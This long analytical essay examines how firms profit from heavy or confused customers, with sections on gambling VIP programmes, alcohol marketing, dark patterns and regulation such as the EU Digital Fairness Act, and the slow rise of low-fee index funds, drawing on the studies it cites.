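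Swedroe's *Gambling Away Your Future* summarises a study by Baker and colleagues that followed the finances of 183,821 American households as states legalised online betting at different times. Frequent bettors, who made deposits in at least half of the months after their first bet, deposited an average of 1,138 dollars a quarter. This was more than 5 per cent of their income, and they tended to earn less than average. In Connecticut, the gamblers who accounted for three-quarters of reported spending had household incomes similar to other gamblers' but were more likely to have left education after high school.

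In the British account data, poorer areas appear to contribute more because more people there play, not because each player loses more. According to NatCen, the research centre that published the wider study, the most deprived areas had 29 per cent of online gaming accounts and 25 per cent of the losses, while the least deprived had 13 per cent of accounts and 15 per cent of losses. These figures measure the deprivation of players' neighbourhoods, which may not match their own wealth.

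Some of the 37.4 per cent of revenue from the top 1 per cent of British gambling accounts comes from people who can afford their hobby and would choose it again, so not all of it should be counted as exploitation. But some revenue from exploited people comes from outside this group, because some problem gamblers spend little.

### What firms do with their best customers

Gambling companies give their biggest customers VIP status, which can include bonus bets, gifts and a personal contact at the company. *Inside the Algorithms Sportsbooks Use to Track Bettors* (Pompliano, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that VIPs were 0.5 per cent of customers at the sportsbook PointsBet and brought in more than 70 per cent of its revenue in 2019 and 2020. If the company chose VIPs partly for their losses, this figure has the same flaw as ranking customers by losses. Even so, a company that earns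 this much from so few people is unlikely to treat them like its other customers.

*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) describes Joe Early, a restaurant manager who lost more than 100,000 dollars. The betting company DraftKings contacted him three times to invite him into its VIP programme. He reached the second-highest level, and the company rewarded him with steak dinners, trips and a chance to shoot baskets in the Boston Celtics' arena. Meanwhile, his betting crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify possible problem gamblers. The company sent him nearly 300 messages about responsible gambling, but he doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and he was receiving promotions at the same time.

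Early is now in recovery and rejects his past gambling, so his case fits the definition of exploitation well. His belief that the VIP perks fuelled his addiction is harder to check, because he might have lost as much without them.

In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), Pearson, a reporter, describes imitating a compulsive gambler on DraftKings for ten weeks and losing 10,000 dollars. About a week in, he lost 1,800 dollars in one night by raising his bets to recover earlier losses, a classic sign of problem gambling. The next day DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme. The first responsible-gambling prompt he received was a legally required one that his betting hadn't triggered. This was one account at one company, so it shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often.

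FanDuel, a rival of DraftKings, told Bloomberg that all its customers can set deposit limits, take a time-out or exclude themselves with a few clicks. These tools could help people who look for them, but few people in the phone experiment had done so.

Sportsbooks can also restrict customers without being asked. Pompliano, who spoke to professional bettors and former employees of large sportsbooks, says the companies use data such as location, payment method and how often someone opens the app to estimate what each account is worth. They then limit or remove winners and press losers to bet more. A company that can limit a winning customer's stakes could presumably limit a losing customer's too, so technical obstacles are unlikely to be the reason it doesn't.

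British enforcement gives some idea of what happens when keeping these customers becomes riskier for firms. Forrest and McHale report that regulators imposed 188 million pounds in penalties on gambling operators from 2017 to March 2023, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts. The Gambling Commission also introduced rules to deter firms from giving VIP status to their heaviest customers. It later reported that the number of customers losing more than 500 pounds a month had fallen by 8 per cent. One large operator said that high spenders' share of its income had fallen from 19 to 5 per cent in three years, though nobody published the operator's definition of a high spender.

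The operators' revenue fell by about 16 per cent, even though they had more active accounts and took more bets. This fits the invented example, in which light customers can't replace the income from heavy ones. The fines alone don't explain the firms' behaviour, because they averaged about 30 million pounds a year when British players were losing 6.4 billion online. Forrest and McHale suggest that the firms were also trying to head off stricter rules that the government was considering.

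### Alcohol

Brewers and distillers want heavy users too. *Recruiting the "Heavy-Using Loyalists of Tomorrow"* examines case studies that the advertising industry wrote about its own campaigns. One, from 2004, says that for Miller Lite to become a large and profitable brand, "we had to attract these young heavy drinkers". A case study of Stella Artois describes one target group as "Headbangers", who judge a lager by its strength.

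These documents are good evidence of what the advertisers intended, but weaker evidence of harm. A campaign that takes heavy drinkers from another beer may not make anyone drink more. The case studies also don't show how much revenue came from dangerous drinking. In *'A recipe for cultural disaster!'*, a study of a proposed alcohol megastore in Darwin, Australia, an interviewee from a non-government organisation says that 10 per cent of people drink half the alcohol. Their share of revenue could be lower, because heavy drinkers may buy cheaper drinks.

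Forrest and McHale argue that alcohol companies can reduce their dependence on heavy users in a way that gambling companies can't. A brewer might earn 50 cents on an ordinary can and a dollar on a premium bottle. It would then earn as much from three bottles as from six cans, so it could make more from moderate drinkers by selling them better beer. A bet is defined by its odds, so a bookmaker who wants more from a light customer has to get him to stake more.

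### Whether more competitors make it worse

Competition should at least make VIP schemes more generous. If a heavy user loses 200 dollars a month, a rival would be willing to spend 100 dollars a month on dinners and bonus bets to win him over, and his present site would have to match the offer. Competition then returns some of his losses, but only if he keeps betting. *Sensible sports betting* (2026), a policy paper from the American Institute for Boys and Men, blames "fierce competition" for products and VIP schemes that extract more from heavy bettors. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a measurement of competition's effect.

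Monopolies can depend just as much on heavy users. At an online casino run by British Columbia's lottery corporation, the top 20 per cent of players accounted for 91.8 per cent of revenue, according to research that Forrest and McHale cite. In Britain, where many firms compete, the figure for online gaming was 90.2 per cent. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Canadian researchers ranked players by their losses, which raises their figure. In Ontario, where a public corporation runs the slot machines, problem gamblers account for about 62 per cent of slot revenue, according to an estimate cited in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*. Connecticut's legal sports betting, with its 51 per cent, belongs to two tribes and the state lottery.

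So an industry can depend on heavy and compulsive users without free entry, but competition may still increase that dependence. The American studies don't settle whether it does, because legalisation makes betting available and lets rival firms in at the same time. Baker and colleagues found that households were betting about eight times as much three years after legalisation as in the first quarter. Competing sportsbooks' advertising could have caused that increase, but so could more people discovering the apps. Wider availability doesn't always produce more problem gamblers. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) quotes the Connecticut researchers, who took the state's fairly low rate of problem gambling as a sign that populations tend to adapt to legal gambling. A better test, which none of these studies includes, would compare places that license one sportsbook with places that license many,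 and ask the same customers about their gambling before and after new firms arrive.

Competition can weaken spending limits, because a gambler who reaches the limit at one firm can move to another. In 2022 Finland's monopoly stopped customers from losing more than 2,000 euros a month on online slots, and they had no licensed rival to move to. The limit was generous, however, and allowed losses of 24,000 euros a year. Germany has several licensed operators but gets a similar effect by applying a single limit of 1,000 euros a month to sports-betting deposits across all of them. Belgium set a limit of 200 euros a week for each website, so a gambler with accounts on five sites can deposit 1,000 euros a week. None of these limits binds unlicensed offshore sites, and a strict one may send the heaviest gamblers there.

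## Manipulative interface design: how common and how effective

FanDuel says its customers can exclude themselves from betting with a few clicks, but it can put the button on the front page or at the bottom of a settings menu. Every shop, newspaper and app that lets people buy, join or leave online has the same control over its interface. In 2010 the British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make.

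Suppose Greta wants a concert ticket. The page shows only two seats left at this price, although hundreds remain (false scarcity). The ticket is listed at $100 until the last screen, where a compulsory $15 fee appears (drip pricing), and the site has already ticked the box for ticket insurance. To refuse a free month of a music magazine, she must click a button labeled "I don't like good deals", an example of shaming from Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If she accepts, the free month becomes a paid subscription unless she cancels (forced continuation), which she can do only by telephone during office hours (obstruction).

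Most of these tricks have little to do with evolved rewards. The late fee and the ticked box catch people who overlook something, as Ben overlooked his stake. False scarcity misinforms Greta, and obstruction works because she puts off a tiresome call. Shaming may draw on an evolved desire for approval. The features most like slot machines are those that keep people on a service or bring them back, such as endless feeds and daily streaks, which regulators usually call addictive design.

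### Persuasion, manipulation and carelessness

A photograph of the band or a truthful notice that two seats are left may also lead Greta to buy a ticket. She could learn exactly why the seller displayed them and still be glad she bought the ticket. A false claim of scarcity stops working once she knows it is false. Shaming and obstruction can work even on someone who recognizes them, but only by making refusal unpleasant or slow, and they give Greta no information about the magazine.

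Careless designers also lead people into choices they don't want, but their mistakes should hurt the company about as often as they help it. If a confusing form makes 50 people renew by accident and 50 cancel by accident, the designer was probably just careless. If 95 accidentally renew and 5 accidentally cancel, the company profits from the confusion, whether or not anyone planned it.

It is not always clear whether a design is manipulative. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists "We're sad to see you go" as a shaming message, though many people would take it as politeness. Asking "are you sure?" once protects customers who clicked the wrong button, but by the fifth screen the question benefits only the seller.

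### Counting dark patterns

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used an automated program to visit about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 English-language shopping sites. The program added products to the basket, went as far as the checkout and saved the text it found. The researchers grouped the text and inspected the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on about 11 per cent of the sites. Of these sites, 183 used deceptive messages, such as countdown timers that ran out without the offer ending.

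They also identified 22 companies that sell such patterns ready-made, so a small shop can copy its rivals without designing anything. A plug-in countdown timer is about as easy to add as the pastries in the coffee cart example, which spread because any owner could put them out. Dark patterns were more common on popular sites, perhaps because the patterns help sites grow or because big sites do more testing.

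The 11 per cent figure is a minimum. The program read text, so it could miss a pale refusal button beside a bright accept button. It never made a purchase, so it did not encounter renewals or the cancellation process. It did not examine phone apps, and a single visit would probably have missed a trick that a site was testing on one visitor in ten.

Human reviewers find much more. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites a 2022 European Commission study in which reviewers examined 75 of the most popular websites and apps in the EU and found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of them. Because the Commission chose them for their popularity, the figure describes the places where Europeans do much of their browsing and buying, not the web as a whole.

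In early 2024, officials from 26 countries checked 642 websites and apps that sell subscriptions, in a sweep organised by the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, a group of national regulators. They found at least one dark pattern on about 76 per cent and more than one on about 67 per cent. Among sellers whose subscriptions renewed automatically, 81 per cent gave buyers no way to turn off renewal while signing up. The European Commission most recently estimated that more than 80 per cent of popular e-commerce sites and apps use manipulative tactics, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*.

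The figures of 11, 97 and 80 per cent don't show a trend, because the researchers looked at different sites and used different methods and definitions. A site counts as having "at least one" pattern whether it shows a harmless "hurry!" banner or makes customers telephone to cancel. To find out how much money or time people lose, researchers have to compare what users do with and without a pattern.

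### Effects on what people choose

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested manipulative design on about 2,000 American adults. After a survey about privacy, they falsely told participants that they had been enrolled in a data protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. One group saw a plain choice to accept or decline. For a second group, the researchers marked acceptance as "recommended", hid the refusal behind "other options" and asked anyone who refused to give a reason. The last group also had to sit through timed screens about identity theft and answer a confusing final question.

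| Version of the screen | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Luguri and Strahilevitz assigned the versions at random, so about 14 of every 100 people in the mild group accepted because of the design and would have declined if simply asked. This is better evidence of exploitation than most sales records, because the plain screen shows what similar people choose when nobody obstructs them. The aggressive version is slightly harder to interpret, since its information about identity theft might have legitimately persuaded some people.

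Participants accepted the plan about equally often whether they were told it would cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month, so the price had no detectable effect. If customers respond to the arrangement of the buttons but not to a tripling of the fee, price competition won't discipline the seller.

Less educated participants were significantly more likely than better educated ones to give in to the mild version. The mild patterns provoked little resentment, while aggressive ones made people angrier, and more of them abandoned the survey. A company that wants repeat customers therefore has a reason to avoid aggressive patterns but much less reason to avoid mild ones, which still more than doubled acceptance. If this holds outside a survey, companies that care about their reputation would have reason to choose subtle manipulation over honest design.

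In a second, larger experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act now didn't increase acceptance. Yet Mathur and colleagues found that low-stock warnings, which also press shoppers to hurry, were the most common pattern. These warnings may work better for concert seats, which can sell out, than for a data plan, which can't. Shops may also add them because they cost almost nothing. A high count of dark patterns can therefore overstate their harm.

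### Late fees on tickets

Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, studied purchases on StubHub, an American site for reselling event tickets. In 2015 the site showed a randomly chosen half of its users the full price from the start, while the other half saw the fees only at the checkout. The second group was about 14 per cent more likely to buy and spent about 21 per cent more in total. Their average purchase was therefore about 6 per cent larger, so showing the fees late led people to choose more expensive tickets as well as to buy more often.

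From early 2014, StubHub showed everyone full prices while its main rivals added fees at the end. After the experiment, it went back to adding fees at the end.

Honest pricing was hard to sustain because buyers compared advertised prices. Suppose one site lists a seat at $115 with everything included, and another lists the same seat at $100 but adds $18 at checkout. Greta compares $115 with $100, chooses the second site and pays $118, which is $3 more than the first site charges. She sees the final price only after she has picked a seat and typed in her card number.

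This differs from the hotel that hides its parking fee. A guest who learns about that fee can come by taxi and keep the cheap room, so the honest hotel gains nothing by warning her. Greta can't avoid a compulsory ticket fee, so the honest site would win her if she compared final prices. But it has to persuade her to go through two checkouts for one ticket and to believe that the other site's fee will be at least 15 dollars.

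Some StubHub users who saw the full price may have bought from a rival whose tickets looked cheaper. The 14 per cent therefore measures what one seller gains by hiding its fees when others hide theirs too. If every site started hiding fees, each would gain less, because some of the extra buyers would only be switching sites, but a site that stopped alone would still lose buyers.

A rule that binds every seller removes this penalty for honesty. If the law makes both sites show the total, Greta sees 115 beside 118 and needs no special knowledge or willpower. The ticket site then keeps the customer it used to lose, so honest firms have a reason to support such a law. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission argues for its new proposal on the grounds that competitors who cut corners should not undercut businesses that follow the rules. eBay achieved a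 similar effect without a law by displaying shipping charges on every listing at once.

Since May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show full prices upfront. In 2026 it warned 97 groups of car dealers that their advertised prices must include all mandatory fees, as Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) reports. Britain has had rules against drip pricing since April 2025.

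### The American fight over cancelling

The FTC has had more trouble with subscriptions, which make money partly because people forget them. In October 2024 it finalized a "click-to-cancel" rule that, according to Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), would have required sellers to disclose the main terms before billing, get separate consent to recurring charges and make cancelling at least as easy as joining.

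The Eighth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect. Inside Privacy's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* explains that the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis, which the law requires when a rule change will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC's new Republican leadership had defended the whole rule in court, although the commissioners had originally split three to two along party lines.

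In March 2026 the FTC restarted the process, but it has not announced a new rule or a timetable. About 30 states have laws of their own. New York City's rule, in force since 1 October 2026, requires sellers to let people cancel the same way they joined and sets penalties of $525 to $3,500 per violation.

The FTC can still sue under older laws, and it used one from 2010 against Amazon. Its complaint alleged that Amazon enrolled people in its Prime membership without clear consent and made them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

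Whether the payment deters other companies depends on how much the practice earned, which isn't clear from the settlement. Amazon's subscription services, of which Prime is the largest, took in about 44 billion dollars in 2024, so the payment equals roughly three weeks of that revenue. But many Prime members knew what they were buying, and only the revenue from the others counts toward what the practice earned. The case also took more than two years from complaint to settlement, and a rule that specifies how cancelling must work would spare the FTC some of that work with the next company.

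### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes the proposal's general ban on interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would cover any business with an online interface for consumers, while an existing EU law with similar wording applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks.

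The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would always be banned, including false scarcity, pre-ticked extras and repeated requests to reconsider. The Commission could add to this list without going back to the legislature. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover offline practices too.

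With a blacklist, regulators don't have to prove, site by site, that a trick changes what people choose, but the list also bans harmless uses of the same designs. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the ban on repeated requests would make it unclear whether standard "are you sure?" messages are legal.

Drip pricing would become illegal as well. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that sellers would have to show full prices, including fees and taxes, from the start. A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed, so if she forgot about it, the service would end without a charge. Cancelling could be no harder than signing up.

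The Commission treats addictive design more gently. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), businesses would have to let adults switch off four kinds of feature:

- autoplay and other uninterrupted content without regular breaks
- notifications that have nothing to do with the user's own activity
- rewards for returning often or at set times, such as streaks
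- features that simulate a personal relationship, as AI companion apps do

Minors would not get these features, partly under a separate proposed law on children's services. For adults, the duty applies only if the business intends the design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would. The proposal doesn't define "excessive". The National Law Review analysis suggests that a company's data may settle whether the duty applies, because a firm that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent would struggle to argue that the effect was unforeseeable.

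### An off switch or an on switch

The Brussels Times quotes several members of the European Parliament who think an off switch is too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, said it leaves all the responsibility with users, although companies design these apps to undermine users' choices. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called it a "historic mistake". Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many consumers want these features and that adults should have "choice and transparency".

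Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the Commission considered switching the features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She is a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, and she expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and the public's irritation became an argument against privacy law. She notes that 58 per cent of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted consumers to opt in. The figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so support for opt-in is weaker than it sounds.

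Adults can have what they want under either default, but the default determines who has to act. The phone experiment favours the critics, because few participants limited their use until the researchers guided them through it, and a settings menu offers no such guidance. A viewer who misses autoplay will also notice when the next episode ends and can turn it on, while someone who would rather be asleep may never think to turn it off.

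The proposal's treatment of shopping supports the same conclusion. The Commission wants to ban pre-ticked boxes because buyers have to notice and reject an extra they never chose. Autoplay that is on by default also makes users reject something they never chose, though they lose time rather than money. Virkkunen could fairly answer that almost nobody wants hidden insurance, whereas plenty of people want the next episode. That answer works better for autoplay than for streaks, which are meant to bring people back on days when they would otherwise have stayed away.

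The Commission estimates that the measures could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year, including the value of lost time. Others should check this estimate because the Commission is proposing the law. Fines in the largest cases could reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

None of this is law. In its briefing *The Digital Fairness Act*, the industry association techUK expects the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, to negotiate for many months. The rules would then apply only twelve months after the law entered into force, probably in 2028 or later. The default could still change, since the Social Democrats want companies to keep addictive features off until a user explicitly asks for them.

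## Index funds: the slow success of a cheaper product

StubHub went back to showing its fees late in the purchase because its rivals' tickets looked cheaper than its own. In the American fund market, the cheaper and plainer product, the index fund, did better. Index funds went on sale in 1976 and took 47 years to reach half the market. They now hold more than half, though no law banned the expensive funds they compete with.

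A fund pools many people's money and invests it. The manager of an active fund picks shares he expects to do well. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. It needs few staff and trades little. Both kinds of fund charge an expense ratio, a yearly fee set as a percentage of the money invested. The fund deducts the fee from its assets, so the investor never gets a bill.

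Suppose Ruth invests 10,000 dollars for 30 years in shares that return 6 per cent a year before fees. Taking the fee off the return each year, she ends up with:

Fee of 0.1 per cent: 10,000 × 1.059³⁰ ≈ 55,800 dollars

Fee of 1 per cent: 10,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 43,200 dollars

The difference of 12,600 dollars is more than she put in.

The more expensive fund could still be worth buying if its manager chose better shares, but active managers as a group can't outperform the market. All investors together own the whole market, so if index funds earn the market's return, everyone else must also earn it on average before fees, and less after paying higher fees. Individual managers can still do better than index funds. Morningstar's *Active Funds Fell Short of Passive Peers in 2023* reports that 47 per cent of nearly 3,000 active funds survived the year and beat the average index fund of their type. Over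 the ten years to June 2019, fewer than a quarter of active funds in American shares outperformed index funds, according to ThinkAdvisor (2019).

### From 11 million dollars to half the market

John Bogle, the founder of Vanguard, launched the first index fund for ordinary investors on 31 August 1976. It raised $11.3 million against a target of $150 million (Vanguard, 2026). That was too little to buy all 500 stocks in the index, so the fund bought 280, according to Morningstar's *The index fund turns 50* (2026). Zweig writes in *Birth of the Index Mutual Fund* that the investment banks selling the fund wanted to return investors' money, but Bogle refused.

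Financial Planning's *First Index Fund Now 25 Years Old* (2001) reported that the fund held 90.6 billion dollars after 25 years. Index funds as a whole still held only 19 per cent of long-term fund assets in 2010, but held 52 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Wealth Professional's *US fund fees hold near record lows*. They overtook active funds in American shares in August 2019. They overtook them in the whole American fund market at the end of 2023, with 13.3 trillion dollars against just over 13.2 trillion, according to Morningstar data cited in the Financial Times' *Passive eclipses active in US fund market as assets swell to $13.3tn*.

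Fees fell over the same decades. Investors in mutual funds that hold shares paid 0.40 per cent on average in 2025, down from just above 1 per cent in the mid-1990s, according to a study by the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade body, reported in InvestmentNews' *Fund fees hold near record lows* (2026). Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on a stock exchange like shares, are cheaper still. *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026) puts the average for share-index ETFs at 0.14 per cent.

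Expensive funds haven't disappeared. In Morningstar's *US Fund Fee Study 2026* (2026), the average active fund in American shares charged 1.00 per cent in 2025, but the average weighted by fund size was only 0.58 per cent, because investors had put most of their money in the cheaper funds. Many expensive funds stayed open but small.

Vanguard estimates that index funds have saved investors about $570 billion in fees since 2000. The estimate assumes that everyone in an index fund would otherwise have bought an active fund at the average fee of the time, though some wouldn't have. It also leaves out anything investors in active funds saved because competition pushed their fees down.

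### Commissions and advertising

In 1976 people often bought funds through brokers, who earned a sales charge called a load. Vanguard's first index fund carried a load of up to 6 per cent, or 600 dollars on Ruth's 10,000. Vanguard dropped the load in early 1977, which made the fund much cheaper for her to buy, but brokers then earned nothing by recommending it. Investors who relied on a broker were therefore unlikely to hear about the cheapest fund.

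A cheap fund also has little money to spend on finding customers. At a fee of 0.1 per cent, Ruth's 10,000 dollars bring the seller 10 dollars a year, against 100 dollars at 1 per cent, so the seller of the expensive fund can spend far more on advertisements and commissions to win her. The curse of debiasing is weak here, because an investor who learns about a fund's fee can avoid it only by leaving the fund, but somebody still has to pay to tell her about it.

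*Index Fund Entry and Financial Product Market Competition* uses the different times at which Vanguard introduced its low-cost index funds to measure how existing funds responded. Funds sold directly to investors cut their fees by 5 per cent of the average fee, while funds sold on a broker's recommendation raised theirs by 6 per cent of the average. If both had charged 1 per cent, they would have moved to 0.95 and 1.06 per cent.

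One plausible reason is that customers who watched fees left the broker-sold funds, and those who stayed were less likely to notice an increase. So the same competitor made the market slightly better for people who shopped for themselves and slightly worse for people who relied on advice. The second effect is the opposite of what Thornton's argument about honest rivals would predict.

### The same shares at thirty times the price

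An investor in an active fund may know the odds and still want a chance of beating the market, so a high fee doesn't prove that the seller exploited him. S&P 500 index funds are a better test of exploitation because they hold nearly the same shares.

Hortaçsu and Syverson (2003), in *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found 85 S&P 500 index funds open to ordinary investors in 2000, counting versions of the same fund with different fees separately. The cheapest charged 0.095 per cent a year and the most expensive 2.68 per cent, nearly 30 times as much. The most expensive fund held 1.1 per cent of the money in the sector, and the cheapest held only 1.4 per cent.

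Free entry didn't lower fees at first. The number of these funds more than quintupled after 1992, but the average fee rose and money shifted towards more expensive funds, many of them new. Hortaçsu and Syverson suggest that newcomers to investing were responsible. The share of American households owning mutual funds rose from 6 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent in 2001, and beginners find it harder to compare funds. A steady supply of newcomers can keep a bad deal profitable, as with credit card fees.

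The funds did differ in some ways that investors might value, such as their age and the number of other funds the company offered. The industry has defended high fees by saying that they also pay for advice and customer service. *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) tested this defense by removing those services.

They asked 730 people to divide a hypothetical 10,000 dollars among four real S&P 500 index funds and paid them according to how the funds then performed. Because the researchers handled the investments, participants received no service from the fund companies, and their best choice was to put everything in the cheapest fund. The participants were Harvard staff, Wharton MBA students, and college students, mostly at Harvard. All received the funds' prospectuses, and a randomly chosen group also received a page listing each fund's fees in dollars.

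| Group | Lowest possible fee | Average fee, prospectuses only | Average fee with fee sheet | All in cheapest fund, prospectuses only | All in cheapest fund with fee sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard staff | $255 | $456 | $432 | 3% | 9% |
| MBA students | $309 | $421 | $366 | 6% | 19% |
| College students | $309 | $431 | $410 | 0% | 10% |

The fee sheet helped, but at least four out of five people in every group still failed to minimise their fees. Each staff member stood to gain about 94 dollars by choosing the cheapest fund over the most expensive. Without the sheet, staff paid more in fees than the 431 dollars that choosing at random would have cost them.

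Past returns misled participants. One fund offered to the students reported a return of 5.9 per cent a year since it opened and another reported 1.3 per cent, mostly because the first opened when the S&P 500 stood at 757 and the second when it stood at 1,047. When the researchers gave college students a sheet of these long-run returns instead of a fee sheet, their average fee rose to 486 dollars. Staff put 38 per cent of their money in the most expensive fund, whose latest prospectus included 2006, a good year for shares, while the others' stopped at 2005.

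Participants who paid higher fees were less confident that they had chosen well and thought it more likely that a professional adviser would change their minds. On reflection, they might well have rejected their choice, which is close to what the definition of exploitation requires. The experiment is limited, though, because the researchers chose funds whose past returns were higher where fees were higher, and never said outright that the cheapest fund was best. In the actual market, Choi and colleagues estimate that investors in S&P 500 funds paid $206 million more in 2007 than they would have in the cheapest fund without a load. That was 58 per cent of their fees, but only 12 cents for every $100 invested.

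Investors are also slow to switch funds. Brown, Egan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do Index Funds Have Market Power?*, estimate that only 3 to 5 per cent of households reconsider their index funds in a given month, and find that a cheap new fund often takes about five years to reach full size. In their model, if every investor reconsidered every month, the average fee would fall by only about a fifth, because people who can't tell which fund is cheap gain little from choosing more often. If they could also compare funds easily, the fee would fall by about four-fifths.

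### What finally moved the money

Evidence against active funds was available before the first index fund opened. Vanguard's *50 years. 50 facts.* notes that the Princeton economist Burton Malkiel called for an index fund in 1973, and that Bogle wrote about how costs reduce returns in his 1951 undergraduate thesis. Vanguard has an interest in this history, but the dates show that good arguments alone didn't attract much money to index funds for decades.

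A change in how advisers are paid probably did more. Advisers who charge clients directly lose no commission by recommending a cheap fund, and a low fund fee leaves more room for their own. According to PLANADVISER's *Popularity of No-Load Mutual Funds Whittles Down Fees*, funds without a yearly marketing and sales charge rose from 46 per cent of sales in 2000 to 92 per cent in 2024. Advisers had less reason to give bad advice once the companies they were judging stopped paying them, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

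However, part of the fall in fund fees may only be a change in whom investors pay. If Ruth used to pay a fund 1 per cent, some of which went to her broker, and now pays 0.1 per cent to the fund and 0.9 per cent to an adviser, she still pays 1 per cent in total.

Workplace pensions mattered too. In a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, the employer chooses a short list of funds and the law requires standard information about their fees. Brown and colleagues found that fees for similar index funds varied only about a fifth as much in these plans as in the wider market. InvestmentNews' *Mutual funds, ETFs are taking a smaller bite out of returns* quotes an Investment Company Institute economist who says 401(k)s have bolstered the move to funds without sales charges. The effect of the disclosure is hard to separate from that of the short list, because a list without bad funds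 protects even employees who couldn't recognise them.

New competitors also lowered prices once enough investors could respond to them. Brown and colleagues calculate that the arrival of ETFs cut the average fee ordinary investors paid for index funds by 39 per cent. They attribute more than half of this to competition and the rest to the lower cost of running an ETF. The figure depends on their model, which also implies that fees would have fallen further if investors had switched funds more quickly and been better able to compare them.

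### Owned by its own customers

Vanguard, which started all this, wasn't an ordinary profit-seeking entrant. Wellington Management, a fund company, fired Bogle in 1974, but he remained chairman of the funds it ran. The funds' directors then set up Vanguard to administer them and made the funds its owners, so the funds' investors also own Vanguard.

Vanguard's ownership takes away the usual reason to overcharge. If an ordinary fund company raises its fee by 0.1 percentage points, Ruth pays 10 dollars more a year, which goes to the company's shareholders. If Vanguard does the same, the money goes to a company that belongs to Ruth and the other investors. Managers may still want larger salaries or a bigger company, but no outside owner is pressing them for profit.

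The story is therefore weak evidence for Thornton's claim that the search for profit produces honest rivals. Morningstar's writer suspects that a founder who owned the company would have kept billions of the savings, and that Bogle could have become a billionaire that way. The writer admires Bogle and disclosed plans to attend Vanguard's anniversary brunch, but the reasoning is sound. Bogle resembles Akerlof and Shiller's heroes more than a trader looking for a chance to profit.

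Profit-seeking firms followed Vanguard in cutting fees. Funds Society reports that Charles Schwab, which has ordinary shareholders, now matches Vanguard's average fee of 0.07 per cent. So competition can hold a fee down once customers expect a low one. The evidence doesn't show whether any of these firms would have gone so low without Vanguard, because none of it compares the American market with a similar one that had no firm owned by its fund investors.

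Customer ownership would protect people less in other industries. Vanguard's customers all want low fees, but in a casino owned by its players, the light gamblers would share the profits from people like Mollie and might vote against turning her away. A bank owned by its customers could likewise use one group's overdraft fees to pay for another group's free accounts.

### Funds launched after the fashion peaks

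ETFs helped make investing cheap, but they also gave sellers a new way to profit from investors' attraction to past returns. The early ETFs held broad sections of the market at low cost. Companies later began to sell specialised ETFs that track a narrow theme and charge more. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2023) finds that these specialised funds lose about 30 per cent, after adjusting for risk, over their first five years.

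The loss arose because the shares these funds held were already overpriced when the funds opened, not because of high fees. Companies launch such funds for themes that have recently done well and are in the news. Swedroe, who summarises the research, says the funds usually appear just after the theme has peaked. Companies needn't intend any harm, since a fund that tracks last year's winners is the easiest to sell.

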